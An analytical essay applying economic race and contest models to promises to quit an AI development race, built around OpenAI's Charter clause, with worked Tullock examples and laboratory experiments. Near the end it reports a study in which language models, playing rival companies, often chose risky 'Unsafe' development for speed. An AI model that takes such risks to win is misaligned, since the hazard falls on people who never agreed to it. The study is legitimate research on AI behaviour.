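# Promises to quit a race and help the leader: how they change rivals' incentives

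## What the pledge promises and how races are modelled

An exit pledge is a promise by one contestant in a race to stop competing and help a rival once a stated condition holds. The contestant makes the promise alone and asks for nothing in return. The races considered here are to develop a new technology, where arriving first is worth much more than arriving second and where haste may endanger everyone, including people who take no part. Economists have studied such races for decades, mostly with companies competing for patents in mind. Their models are the best available tools for working out how a pledge would change rivals' behaviour.

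### The Charter clause

The best-known exit pledge is a clause in the Charter that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, published in 2018. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The company worries that the last stretch of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the Charter states, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

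The trigger is the condition that obliges the pledger to stop. Here it is a rival's closeness to AGI, which the clause specifies only by example, as better-than-even odds that the rival will succeed within two years. These odds are a forecast, so somebody has to estimate them; they can't be observed like a product launch. The rival must also get close before the pledger does, so applying the trigger requires comparing the two as well as assessing the rival.

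The rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" as well as close to winning. The clause would not apply to a reckless project, even one a month from success. The Charter does not define either term or specify who judges whether a rival qualifies, so the pledger decides by default.

A contestant could fulfil the duty to stop or the duty to assist without fulfilling the other. Stopping removes a competitor, while assisting adds to what the remaining project can do. Neither duty is precisely defined. A company that stopped training its most advanced systems but kept selling existing products might or might not have stopped competing, and assistance could mean researchers, computing power, safety findings or money. OpenAI leaves these details to case-by-case agreements, so although the promise is one-sided, carrying it out requires the rival to accept the help. The rival cannot know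 beforehand how much help it will get.

In the Charter, the company also counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others reach safe and beneficial AGI, so by its own standards, stepping aside would not be a pure loss. It also holds that it must stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, which makes it a serious contestant. If it had no prospect of winning, its promise to quit would not remove a real competitor from the race.

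*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), submitted to a US House subcommittee that April, includes the full text of OpenAI's charter. Clark, then the company's strategy and communications director, hoped that such public commitments would become a norm among private companies. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

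### Two ways to shorten a race

A pledge might shorten a race by ending the competition earlier or by causing the technology to arrive earlier. These effects are easy to confuse, but a pledge can have one without the other.

Suppose two developers would otherwise race for two more years until one succeeds. If the pledger steps aside today, the competition ends two years early, but the technology might still arrive in one year, two or four, depending on how much the pledger's help is worth and what the rival does once it has no competitor. The worry in the Charter is about competition without time for precautions, so a later arrival would suit its purpose, and a much earlier one might defeat it. Rivals who hear of the promise might also hurry to reach the trigger, and the pledger might then refuse to stop. In that case, the technology would arrive sooner and the competition would run to the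 end.

### Prizes, effort and the Tullock contest

In economics, a contest is any situation in which several parties spend resources to win a prize. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* groups patent races with elections, lawsuits, wars and sports leagues. The prize, V, is the value of winning. Effort is whatever a contestant spends on winning, measured in the same units as the prize, and the contestant does not get it back. In a race to AGI, effort would include chips, electricity and researchers' time.

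What remains is a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. A common choice goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. If contestant A spends x and contestant B spends y, A wins with probability

p = x/(x + y).

This works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is a ticket. More effort always raises the chance of winning but never guarantees it, and each extra ticket adds less than the one before.

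How much will each side spend? A's expected gain, net of effort, is Vx/(x + y) − x. A should go on spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Differentiating with respect to x, that happens when

Vy/(x + y)² = 1.

Swapping x and y gives B's condition, Vx/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, and substituting gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends V/4. This pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the general result that each of n equal contestants spends (n − 1)V/n².

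The running example uses invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than as estimates. With a prize of V = 100, each side spends 25, wins half the time, and has an average net gain of 25. If A alone cuts its effort to 20, its chance of winning falls to 44.4% and its net gain to 24.4. If A alone raises its effort to 30, its net gain falls to 24.5. Together the two sides spend half the prize's value, though a coin toss would give each the same chance of winning without any spending.

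If B spends some other amount y instead of 25, A's best reply is √(Vy) − y. This is 16 when B spends 4, rises to 25 when B spends 25, falls back to 16 when B spends 64, and reaches zero when B spends 100. Corchón notes that, in general, the best reply neither always rises nor always falls with the opponent's effort. A contestant may therefore relax or press harder when its opponent eases off, depending on where the two start, which is one reason to work through the effects of a promised exit with a model instead of guessing.

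Most races are not level. Let θ, the leader's advantage, be the number of times more effective a unit of the leader's effort is than a unit of the laggard's. If the leader spends x and the laggard spends y, the leader wins with probability

p = θx/(θx + y).

The leader now stops spending where Vθy/(θx + y)² = 1, and the laggard where Vθx/(θx + y)² = 1. Both sides therefore again spend the same amount, x = y = θV/(1 + θ)², and the leader wins with probability θ/(1 + θ). In the running example θ = 3. The table adds a level race and a very lopsided one for comparison.

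| Leader's advantage (θ) | Effort by each side | Leader's chance | Leader's net gain | Laggard's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 |

The laggard exerts as much effort as the leader, but this result depends on both sides valuing the prize equally and having the same cost of effort. Corchón shows that a contestant who values the prize more exerts more effort. The table also shows that effort falls as the lead grows, because extra effort by either side then changes the odds very little.

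Other papers vary this formula or replace it. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives each contestant its own efficiency and its own elasticity, a measure of how strongly results respond to effort. The running example sets the elasticity to one, where two equal contestants would spend 25 each. At one half, they would spend 12.5 each. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard choosing between racing and a moratorium. It uses a logistic curve, in which the odds depend on the lead divided by the technological uncertainty. A lead about 1.1 times the uncertainty gives the frontrunner a 75% chance of winning when both pause, the same odds as θ = 3.

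In that model, too, the loser of a safe race keeps something. This reduces effort, which depends on the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. If second place in the level race were worth 40, the gap would shrink to 60 and each side would spend 15. An exit pledge affects this gap because it changes what a rival gets by reaching the trigger first.

### Adding time

The Tullock formula gives each racer's chance of winning and how much the racers spend, but not when the race will end. Patent-race models add the timing by making the chance of success per unit of time depend on effort. Suppose A's chance of success over any short interval is x times the interval's length, and B's is y times its length. The expected wait until one of them succeeds is then 1/(x + y), and A's chance of succeeding first is x/(x + y), which is the Tullock formula again.

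When a race model includes time, it shows that ending the competition at once can delay the technology. In a worked example from *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008), the winner takes everything, each of two firms exerts an effort of 0.1667, and the race lasts three years on average. If the firms collude to maximise their joint profit, each exerts only 0.0853 and the expected wait grows to about 5.9 years. The paper does not cover a single firm working alone, but the same equations give that firm an effort of about 0.11 and a wait of about nine years. The wait would therefore triple if one firm stopped without helping the other, and roughly double if the two pooled their laboratories.

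Ending rivalry instead brings the technology forward when the loser can copy the winner immediately and at no cost. Under rivalry, each firm then holds back effort in the hope that the other will pay for the discovery. Doraszelski finds efforts of 0.0726 under rivalry and 0.1290 under collusion, which correspond to waits of about 6.9 and 3.9 years. Which case is closer to AGI depends on how much of the benefit the loser would share. Developers disagree about that, and a pledger that counts a rival's success as fulfilling its own mission presumably thinks the share is high.

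How contestants respond to a rival quitting also depends on when they pay. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) compares two earlier models of winner-take-all races. In Loury's, firms commit their whole budget at the start, and each spends less when there are more rivals. In Lee and Wilde's, firms pay as they go until somebody wins, and each spends more when there are more rivals. If one firm quit, the others would therefore spend more in Loury's model and less in Lee and Wilde's. Reinganum prefers the pay-as-you-go model because real firms can stop spending once a rival has won. AI developers do some of each, since they can't recover most of what they spend on a data centre but can stop paying for a research team.

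These models are a poor fit for a trigger because they are memoryless. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in such models, what firms have learned from past effort is irrelevant to their current effort. A firm ten years into its project is no closer to success than one that started today. Better-than-even odds of success within two years correspond to a success rate above about 0.35 a year, and in a memoryless race at constant effort, a rival either exceeds that rate from the first day or never does. A rival can come close to AGI only if the model allows for progress towards it, so a model of an exit pledge needs at least two stages, one before the trigger and one after it.

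### Reasoning backward

In a race with stages, a contestant's best choice today depends on what everyone will do later. Game theorists solve such problems by working backwards from the end. They find what each contestant would want to do at the last decision, treat that as known, then do the same for the decision before it, and so on until they reach the present.

If a pledger is the laggard at the trigger and θ = 3, racing on would bring it 6.25 on average, so it will want to stop only if stopping and helping is worth more than that. The rival can make the same calculation, and it chooses its effort before the trigger based on whether it expects the pledger to stop. When the pledger first decides whether to publish the promise, it has to allow for the rival's response.

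In this procedure, a promise changes earlier choices only if others expect the promiser to want to keep it when the time comes, or expect somebody to enforce it. The procedure also assumes that players look well ahead and calculate coolly. People in laboratory versions of the Tullock contest regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount, so a prediction that a pledge will raise or lower effort deserves more trust than any exact figure.

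The basic contest also leaves out danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies patent-race models to AI developers, treats the hazard that each developer imposes on the others as a part of the pressure to race, separate from discounting and the contest itself. A model of an exit pledge has to include both the contest and the hazard if it is to be used to answer several questions. What does a contestant do on falling behind when nobody has promised anything? Does a promised exit make rivals run harder towards the trigger, and does the harm from that haste outweigh the benefit of the calm afterwards? Are rivals more careful before the trigger, given that only a safety-conscious project qualifies? When the trigger comes, will the pledger still want to stop? What happens if each side believes that it is ahead, or if a third contestant has promised nothing?

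## What a trailing contestant does when nobody has made a promise

A promise to quit matters most in races where the trailing contestant would otherwise keep going. If the trailing contestant would give up anyway once its rival came close to the goal, the promise would change little, because the rival would already expect it to quit.

In the running example, the laggard would always keep racing. The continuation values L and F are the leader's and the laggard's net gains from racing on, which are 56.25 and 6.25 when θ = 3. In general, F = V/(1 + θ)². This shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero, because a laggard with poor chances can reduce its effort to match.

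A real laboratory can't shrink without limit, because a serious attempt needs a minimum of staff and computing power. Suppose this minimum adds a flat 5 units to each side's costs. The laggard still stays when θ = 3, with an expected gain of 1.25 after all costs, but quits once θ passes about 3.5. If the flat cost is 30, only one contestant can profitably compete, even in a level race. With two, each would expect to gain 25 before the flat cost and so lose 5 overall, whereas a contestant with no competitor could keep almost 70. Some of the best-known models of leaders and laggards begin with a race in which only one contestant can profitably compete.

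### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a firm with a tiny head start can drive its competitor out. In their simplest model, research costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, so research loses money at first and pays off later. The project is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. Firm 1 starts slightly before firm 2, and a firm that stops cannot return.

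Suppose both firms carry on. Once a firm has enough experience, its prospects are good enough that it would stay even if its competitor never left. Firm 1 reaches that point first, since it started first and both gain experience at the same speed. From then on firm 1 will not leave, so firm 2, which would lose money by staying, has to quit. Firm 2 can work this out at the start. Anything it spends before firm 1 reaches that point buys only a small chance of an early lucky discovery, which is not worth the cost, so it quits immediately. The economists call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small lead.

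Discovery in this model still depends on luck, and firm 2 might have almost the same chance of winning as firm 1 if both stayed in the race. Firm 2 quits because it can never become the favourite. Whether a trailing firm quits depends on whether it can leapfrog, the paper's term for overtaking the leader in experience.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line for a prize they cannot share. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage of the race. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the line, the value it puts on the prize, its patience and its efficiency. A contestant that is slightly behind but wants the prize much more may therefore be the one that stays in the race.

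In such a race, a promise to quit would do almost nothing for the leader, which already runs at the pace it would choose alone. But this holds only if the race has room for just one contestant and the laggard is sure that it cannot get ahead. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because developers earn money from existing products while they race, and new methods can change who is ahead.

### When the laggard can still overtake

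Fudenberg and colleagues then split the research into two stages, with a preliminary invention at the end of the first. A firm with less experience may now stay in the race because it could get lucky, finish the first stage early and become the favourite.

This version resembles a race with a trigger if finishing the first stage counts as coming close to the goal. To see how the laggard decides, suppose the prize is 100, nobody discounts the future, and a firm in the final stage spends 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. A firm alone in that stage expects a net gain of (0.5 × 100 − 10)/0.5 = 80. If two firms are in it, each expects 40, because the race ends twice as fast and each wins half the time.

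Now suppose a laggard is still in the first stage when its rival completes that stage. The laggard also spends 10 a year, and its chance of completing the stage is 0.2 a year. Doing so would bring it level, which is worth 40, so research brings in 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year on average. That is less than the 10 it costs, so the laggard quits. If its chance were 0.3 a year, research would bring in 12 and the laggard would stay in the race.

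Before either firm finishes the first stage, each with a chance of 0.2 a year, both know that the first to finish can expect its competitor to quit, and so can expect 80. Research is therefore worth 16 a year to each firm, and both compete. They race hard to the trigger, and then the laggard quits without having promised to. A pledge would change the behaviour of a laggard with a chance of 0.3, but one with a chance of 0.2 would quit anyway.

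A laggard can also catch up if its competitor is slow to notice. In another of the paper's models, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take two steps. If the laggard is two or more steps behind, it quits, because even at full speed it would be behind in the next period.

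When the laggard is one step behind, both contestants randomise. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the leader expected the laggard to quit, it would save money by taking a single step, but the laggard could then take a double step, tie, and collect half the prize for 20. If the leader always took a double step to prevent this, the laggard would quit and the leader's extra spending would be wasted. In the only equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 40% of the time and the laggard quits 76% of the time. The laggard ties in about one race in ten, and its expected gain is zero.

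Shorter delays reduce the largest gap at which a laggard will still compete. As the delay approaches zero, the model approaches ε-preemption, in which any lead is decisive. A larger prize makes no difference to a laggard two steps behind, since it cannot win whatever it spends. But in the running example, a larger prize keeps a laggard in the race, because even a weak contestant has some chance of winning. With the flat cost of 5, multiplying the prize by ten raises the lead at which the laggard quits from about 3.5 to about 13. The enormous value of AGI is therefore a reason for a laggard to persist only if luck still plays a large part.

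### Uncertain progress and lower effort

Harris and Vickers (1987) and Grossman and Shapiro (1987) studied races in which firms choose how hard to work and progress is uncertain. According to Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), both papers extended Loury's model of random discovery to two stages and found that competition is most intense when the firms are close together. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) classes both under "increasing dominance", a pattern in which the follower tends to fall further behind but a small lead does not settle the race.

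A variant of the running example shows why. In this variant, the two sides are equally effective, and each stage is a Tullock contest whose winner moves one step forward. The prize is still 100. The leader needs one more step to win, and the laggard needs two.

If the laggard wins the next step, the sides are level with one step to go, which is worth 25 to each, as in the level race above. If it loses, it loses the race and gets nothing, so it has 25 to gain from winning the step. The leader gets 100 if it wins the step and an expected 25 if it loses, so it has 75 to gain. When two sides value a Tullock prize differently, their efforts are proportional to their values. The leader spends about 14.1 and the laggard about 4.7, so the leader wins the step three times in four.

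| Position | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance of the whole prize | Laggard's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, one step each | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| Laggard one step behind | 14.1 | 4.7 | 12.5% | 1.6 |

How hard a trailing contestant competes depends on whether it has further to go than the leader or is only less effective. A contestant with further to go eases off because a success would only bring it level, with an expensive contest still to come. The leader has more to gain from the same step because winning it avoids that contest. The gap therefore tends to widen, but the trailing contestant stays in as long as it can compete on a small scale. In the main running example, the trailing contestant is only less effective, and it spends as much as the leader.

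A trailing contestant can also switch to riskier research. In *Hail Mary Pass*, followers can make risky moves, and a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest in the hope that one will succeed. *Two Ways to the Top* gives both firms a standard technology and a "crazy" one, a long shot that lets a follower pass the leader with a single success. Followers switch to the long shot once the gap is large enough. Making the long shot cheaper raises a distant follower's effort, but it lowers effort when the firms are close, because falling behind then does less harm and pulling ahead is less profitable. If a laggard's gamble involves skipping safety work, its promised exit would remove more danger than one would expect from its modest effort.

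### Giving up after bad news

Contestants also leave because they learn the project is harder than they had hoped. Lippman and McCardle studied this kind of exit in 1987 in a race with learning, and *Hail Mary Pass* places their model in the increasing-dominance group as well.

Song and Zhao's model shows how learning drives firms out. Two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible. If it is possible, each solves it at a rate H; if not, nobody ever will. Let α be the initial probability that it is possible. As long as both firms would announce a success at once, the probability after time t without an announcement is

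αe^(−2Ht)/(αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

If α is one half and H is 0.5 a year, two years of silence reduce the probability from 50% to about 12%. Research costs the same each month while its expected return keeps falling, so every firm has a date when it will quit if it has not solved the stage. Close to that date, a firm that succeeds keeps quiet and waits for its competitor to leave.

Competition can make firms quit too soon. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, one firm working alone is more likely to complete the project than two firms racing. Each racing firm fears both that the stage is impossible and that it will come second, so both quit earlier than a single firm would. In such a race, one contestant's early withdrawal could raise the chance that somebody succeeds.

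Once a pledge's trigger is met, learning is less likely to make the pledge redundant by leading a laggard to quit anyway. If a rival probably has AGI within reach, that is evidence that AGI is possible, which should encourage a laggard that had begun to doubt it. Song and Zhao describe an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's visible success always benefits its opponent by showing that the work is easier than it might have been. Contestants that quit from discouragement would mostly have left before anyone came close.

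### Which races leave room for a pledge

A trailing contestant will quit without a promise if a serious attempt has a large unavoidable cost, only one contestant can win, and it can see that it will not regain the lead. A promise to help the leader could still make a difference, because a firm that quits only because it has been beaten has no reason to hand over its researchers or computing power.

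The promise to stop has more effect where luck matters, where a trailing contestant can continue at reduced scale, or where one breakthrough could change the order. The Charter's example of a trigger suggests such a race. Better-than-even odds of success within two years can leave almost a 50% chance that the leader will still be working after two years, which would give a trailing contestant a long time to find a breakthrough.

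A pledge to quit can reduce competition most when the gap is small, because nearly level contestants put in the most effort. But the pledger also gives up more by quitting then. In the two-step race above, a laggard one step behind gives up 1.6 by leaving, while a level contestant gives up 25. A pledge that applies only when the pledger is far behind requires little sacrifice, but it also doesn't reduce competition much.

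### Patent races in the laboratory

Experimental results don't fit the theory neatly, mainly because people often keep competing when the theory predicts they will quit. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), which tested the 1987 Harris and Vickers model with human players, reports "only limited support to the theory." Leaders did not invest more than followers, except when the followers were far behind, and the race did not move towards monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level invested more near the end, as predicted, but this may not have been because they were level, since investment generally rose with progress.

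*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment in which people competed for a series of prizes with no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether the competition lasts or one side becomes an entrenched leader. The players responded to those changes much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions one side tended to become entrenched as leader. The working paper also reports that investment was highest when rivals were close. The researchers explain the players' behaviour with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, with little need to assume a taste for rivalry.

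The most detailed figures on trailing players come from Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025). They ran 470 races with 94 participants, using a version of the delayed-information race by Fudenberg and colleagues. Players raced to 16 points for a prize of 20 units of laboratory money. In each round, a player could make no effort, buy one point for 0.2 units, or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each also received one free point, to represent what firms learn from each other. Players could see each other's past choices and scores. In theory, anyone two or more points behind should stop investing.

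| Points behind | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Players two points behind chose maximum effort in most rounds. Nearly everyone stopped only when they were five or more points behind, choosing no effort in 94% of decisions on average. Players did not have to leave for good, so a round without effort could also be a pause.

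Persistence seldom worked, since players who started in front won about 95% of the time. But high effort for one round cost only 4% of the prize, so trying for a round or two was a small mistake, and behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session. An AI developer that spends billions on one more attempt has stronger reasons to calculate carefully, though its investors and staff may not want to stop.

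Leaders responded to the pressure by choosing high effort 73% of the time when they were two points ahead, although they should have cruised. In races that began with a two-point gap, the pairs wasted 20% of their potential earnings when the finish was far away and 10% when it was near. The theory predicts no waste in those races because the follower quits at the start. A follower who really did quit could therefore have saved both sides money.

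Kassab and Xie also summarise two earlier experiments relevant to a laggard's choices. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger product-market competition led level firms to spend more on research and laggards to spend less. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating on research and working independently. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This is discouraging for an exit pledge, which commits a trailing contestant to help the leader at that point. However, Silipo's players had made no public promise and shared no interest in a safe outcome.

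### Races between speed and safety

None of these patent races included danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added it in an online game in which pairs of people played rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front received 100 units.

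A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that harms everyone. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

The planned tests found no effects. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The findings about the state of the race come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied each other. In the fullest statistical model, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80%.

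The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the model omits the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. A simpler model, which does not let the effect of a lead vary with the previous round's choices, shows no tendency for trailing players to take more risk.

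The rules also let a player who was sure to lose choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra pay without any risk, because only winners and those who tied could suffer a setback. Some real laggards may be in a similar position, if they have little left to lose. But a developer whose unsafe system causes an accident still faces the consequences, even if it is in second place.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models in place of people and added races of three to five players. In the two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Human players averaged 56% and differed from one another much more than copies of most models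 did.

The researchers reported the effect of position in the larger races for two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1% when in last place. But when the prompt described the company's head as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63.2%) than in last place (50.2%). GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to position. Without such a description, it chose Unsafe about 85% of the time wherever it stood.

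Part of the reversal may arise because Unsafe development is faster, so a player that often chooses it is more likely to be leading, whether or not a lead affects its next choice. This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of position in the human data. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than position did. Across the models tested with different wordings, moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

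It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not report results from this test for the models whose choices they compared with people's, so those choices are poor evidence of how a capable AI system would reason about falling behind.

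In the experiments with people, trailing contestants mostly persisted when the gap was small and gave up when it was large, but the evidence on whether they took more risks is mixed. None of these experiments tests a promise to quit. Players in both AI-race games could not leave, so those who fell behind could only keep to the safe pace or speed up. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment and coordinated slowdown among the extensions they want to see. A direct test would let one player announce an exit condition before the race begins and compare both players' choices with those in races that allowed no announcements.

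## How a promised exit changes the effort rivals put in

We can show how an exit pledge affects effort by adding a stage before the trigger to the running example. In this first stage, A and B are equally effective and compete in a Tullock contest to reach the trigger point. Whoever gets there first leads in the second stage, which is the earlier uneven race with V = 100 and θ = 3. Each side spends 18.75 in that race, leaving the leader with an expected payoff of L = 56.25 and the follower with F = 6.25.

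Reaching the trigger point first is valuable only because the leader's position is better than the laggard's. A contestant's stake is what it gets by arriving first minus what it gets by arriving second, here 56.25 − 6.25 = 50. Equal contestants each spend a quarter of the stake, or 12.5. If both are certain to race on, together they spend 25 before the trigger and 37.5 after it, a total of 62.5, and each has an expected net gain of 18.75.

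Protopappas (2025), in *Optimal Timing in Competition for Advantage*, analyses almost the same race, except that winning the first stage lowers a player's cost of effort in the second stage instead of making that effort more effective. If the players are equally able and the winner's cost of effort falls to a third, the winner can expect 0.5625 of the prize and the loser 0.0625, exactly as here. Both players put more effort into the first stage when the advantage from winning it is larger.

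### What a believed promise changes

Suppose A publishes an exit pledge, B meets the pledge's other conditions, and B is certain that A will keep it (whether A would is discussed later). If B reaches the trigger point first, A stops and helps. B then collects the whole 100 without further spending, and A receives the assistance value, a. If A reaches the trigger point first, the pledge does not apply and both keep racing as before.

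B's stake is now V − F = 100 − 6.25 = 93.75. A's stake is L − a, because second place now brings it a instead of 6.25. With unequal stakes, A stops spending where v_A·y/(x + y)² = 1 and B where v_B·x/(x + y)² = 1, writing x for A's effort and y for B's. Dividing one condition by the other shows that efforts are in the same ratio as stakes. Substituting back gives

effort of i = vᵢ²vⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ)²,

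and i's chance of arriving first is vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ). Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, use the same formula.

A's stake is 36.25 if a = 20 and 56.25 if a = 0, the case where A gains nothing from B's success or from helping.

| | No pledge | Pledge, a = 20 | Pledge, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's effort before the trigger | 12.5 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| A's effort before the trigger | 12.5 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
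| Combined effort before the trigger | 25 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Chance that B arrives first | 50% | 72% | 62.5% |
| Expected effort after the trigger | 37.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Expected total effort | 62.5 | 36.6 | 49.2 |
| A's expected net gain | 18.75 | 22.8 | 7.9 |
| B's expected net gain | 18.75 | 55.0 | 42.9 |

In both cases, B races harder to the trigger but the two sides spend less overall, because the contest now ends after the trigger. Reaching the trigger first is now worth 100 to B, up from 56.25. Of the extra 43.75, 18.75 is effort B no longer has to spend on the second stage, and 25 comes from removing the one-in-four chance that A would have overtaken it. This higher value leads to more effort before the trigger, which offsets some of the effort saved afterward.

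A's reaction depends on how much it values coming second. With a = 20, second place is much better than before, and A eases off. With a = 0, second place is worse than the 6.25 A could have expected from racing on, so A also tries a little harder to avoid it. A pledger that dislikes its own promise therefore adds to the effort before the trigger. Once a exceeds about 39, A competes so weakly that B can win the first stage with less than its original effort of 12.5. Combined effort before the trigger rises only if a is below about 22, while expected total effort is below 62.5 whenever a is zero or more.

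Most of the benefit goes to the rival, B, whose expected gain more than doubles in both cases. Compared with a race to the end with no pledge, A does better only if a is above about 15, because the promise lowers its chance of arriving first and makes it give up its place in the second stage.

B might also have to pay for A's cooperation, such as through a share of profits. If the 20 comes out of B's prize, arriving first is worth 80 and B's stake is 73.75. B then spends 16.3 before the trigger, A spends 8.0, and the expected total is 36.7. The payment reduces the rush before the trigger by about two and a half units but leaves total effort almost unchanged. A pledger can therefore calm the approach to the trigger with fairly little sacrifice by charging for help, provided the rival still accepts the deal.

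### A new finishing line

A pledge increases early effort most when reaching the trigger point first would otherwise give little advantage. If θ = 1, arriving first leaves the two sides level in the second stage, so neither has any reason to spend on it without a pledge. With a believed pledge and a = 0, B spends 14.1 and A spends 4.7.

Those are the efforts of the leader and the laggard in the two-step race described earlier, where one contestant needed one more success and the other needed two. They match because B now needs one success to win everything, while A needs to reach the trigger and then win the second stage. The pledge therefore puts A a step behind from the start.

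| Leader's advantage (θ) | Effort before the trigger, without and with pledge | Expected total effort, without and with pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 18.75 | 50 → 31.25 |
| 3 | 25 → 35.2 | 62.5 → 49.2 |
| 9 | 40 → 44.6 | 58 → 52.7 |

The table assumes a = 0. When arriving first already gives a ninefold advantage, the contest is nearly over at the trigger even without the pledge, so the pledge changes little. When the advantage is small, the pledge reduces total effort the most, but it also creates a race to the trigger, which nobody cared about before. If the trigger is a test score or a forecast, B has a reason to work on meeting that condition as well as on the technology itself.

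### From effort to time

To convert effort into dates, we assume that contestants commit their effort at the start of each stage, as in Loury's patent race, and that the rate of success is proportional to effective effort. Baye and Hoppe (2003) formally connect contests and patent races in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. We also assume that each stage takes two years on average without a pledge.

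Before the trigger, effort rises from 25 to 26.1 when a = 20, which shortens the average wait from 2 years to 1.9. When a = 0, effort rises to 35.2 and the wait falls to 1.4 years.

The basic model gives no sensible finish date after the trigger, because B spends nothing once A has left, and a project with no effort never finishes. If B instead keeps spending 18.75, as it would have in a continued race, the average wait is 2.67 years, compared with 2 years if both keep racing. Each unit of a leader's effort counts triple, so effective effort is 56.25 with B alone and 75 with both racing. If A's team joins B, puts in the same 18.75 and becomes as effective as B's own team, effective effort rises to 112.5 and the wait falls to 1.33 years. B's finishing costs also lower its stake to 75, which reduces combined effort before the trigger to 24.4 (a = 20) or 32.1 (a = 0).

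| | Average years of competition | Years until the technology arrives, A only stops | Years until the technology arrives, A's team joins B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Pledge, a = 20 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Pledge, a = 0 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The pledge shortens the period of competition by more than a year in every case. Whether the technology comes sooner depends mainly on what "assist" means. If A only steps aside, the technology arrives at about the same time or half a year later. If A's people contribute fully to the leader's project, it arrives several months earlier. A pledger that wants more time before the technology arrives should therefore help make the work safer but not faster, as far as it can separate the two.

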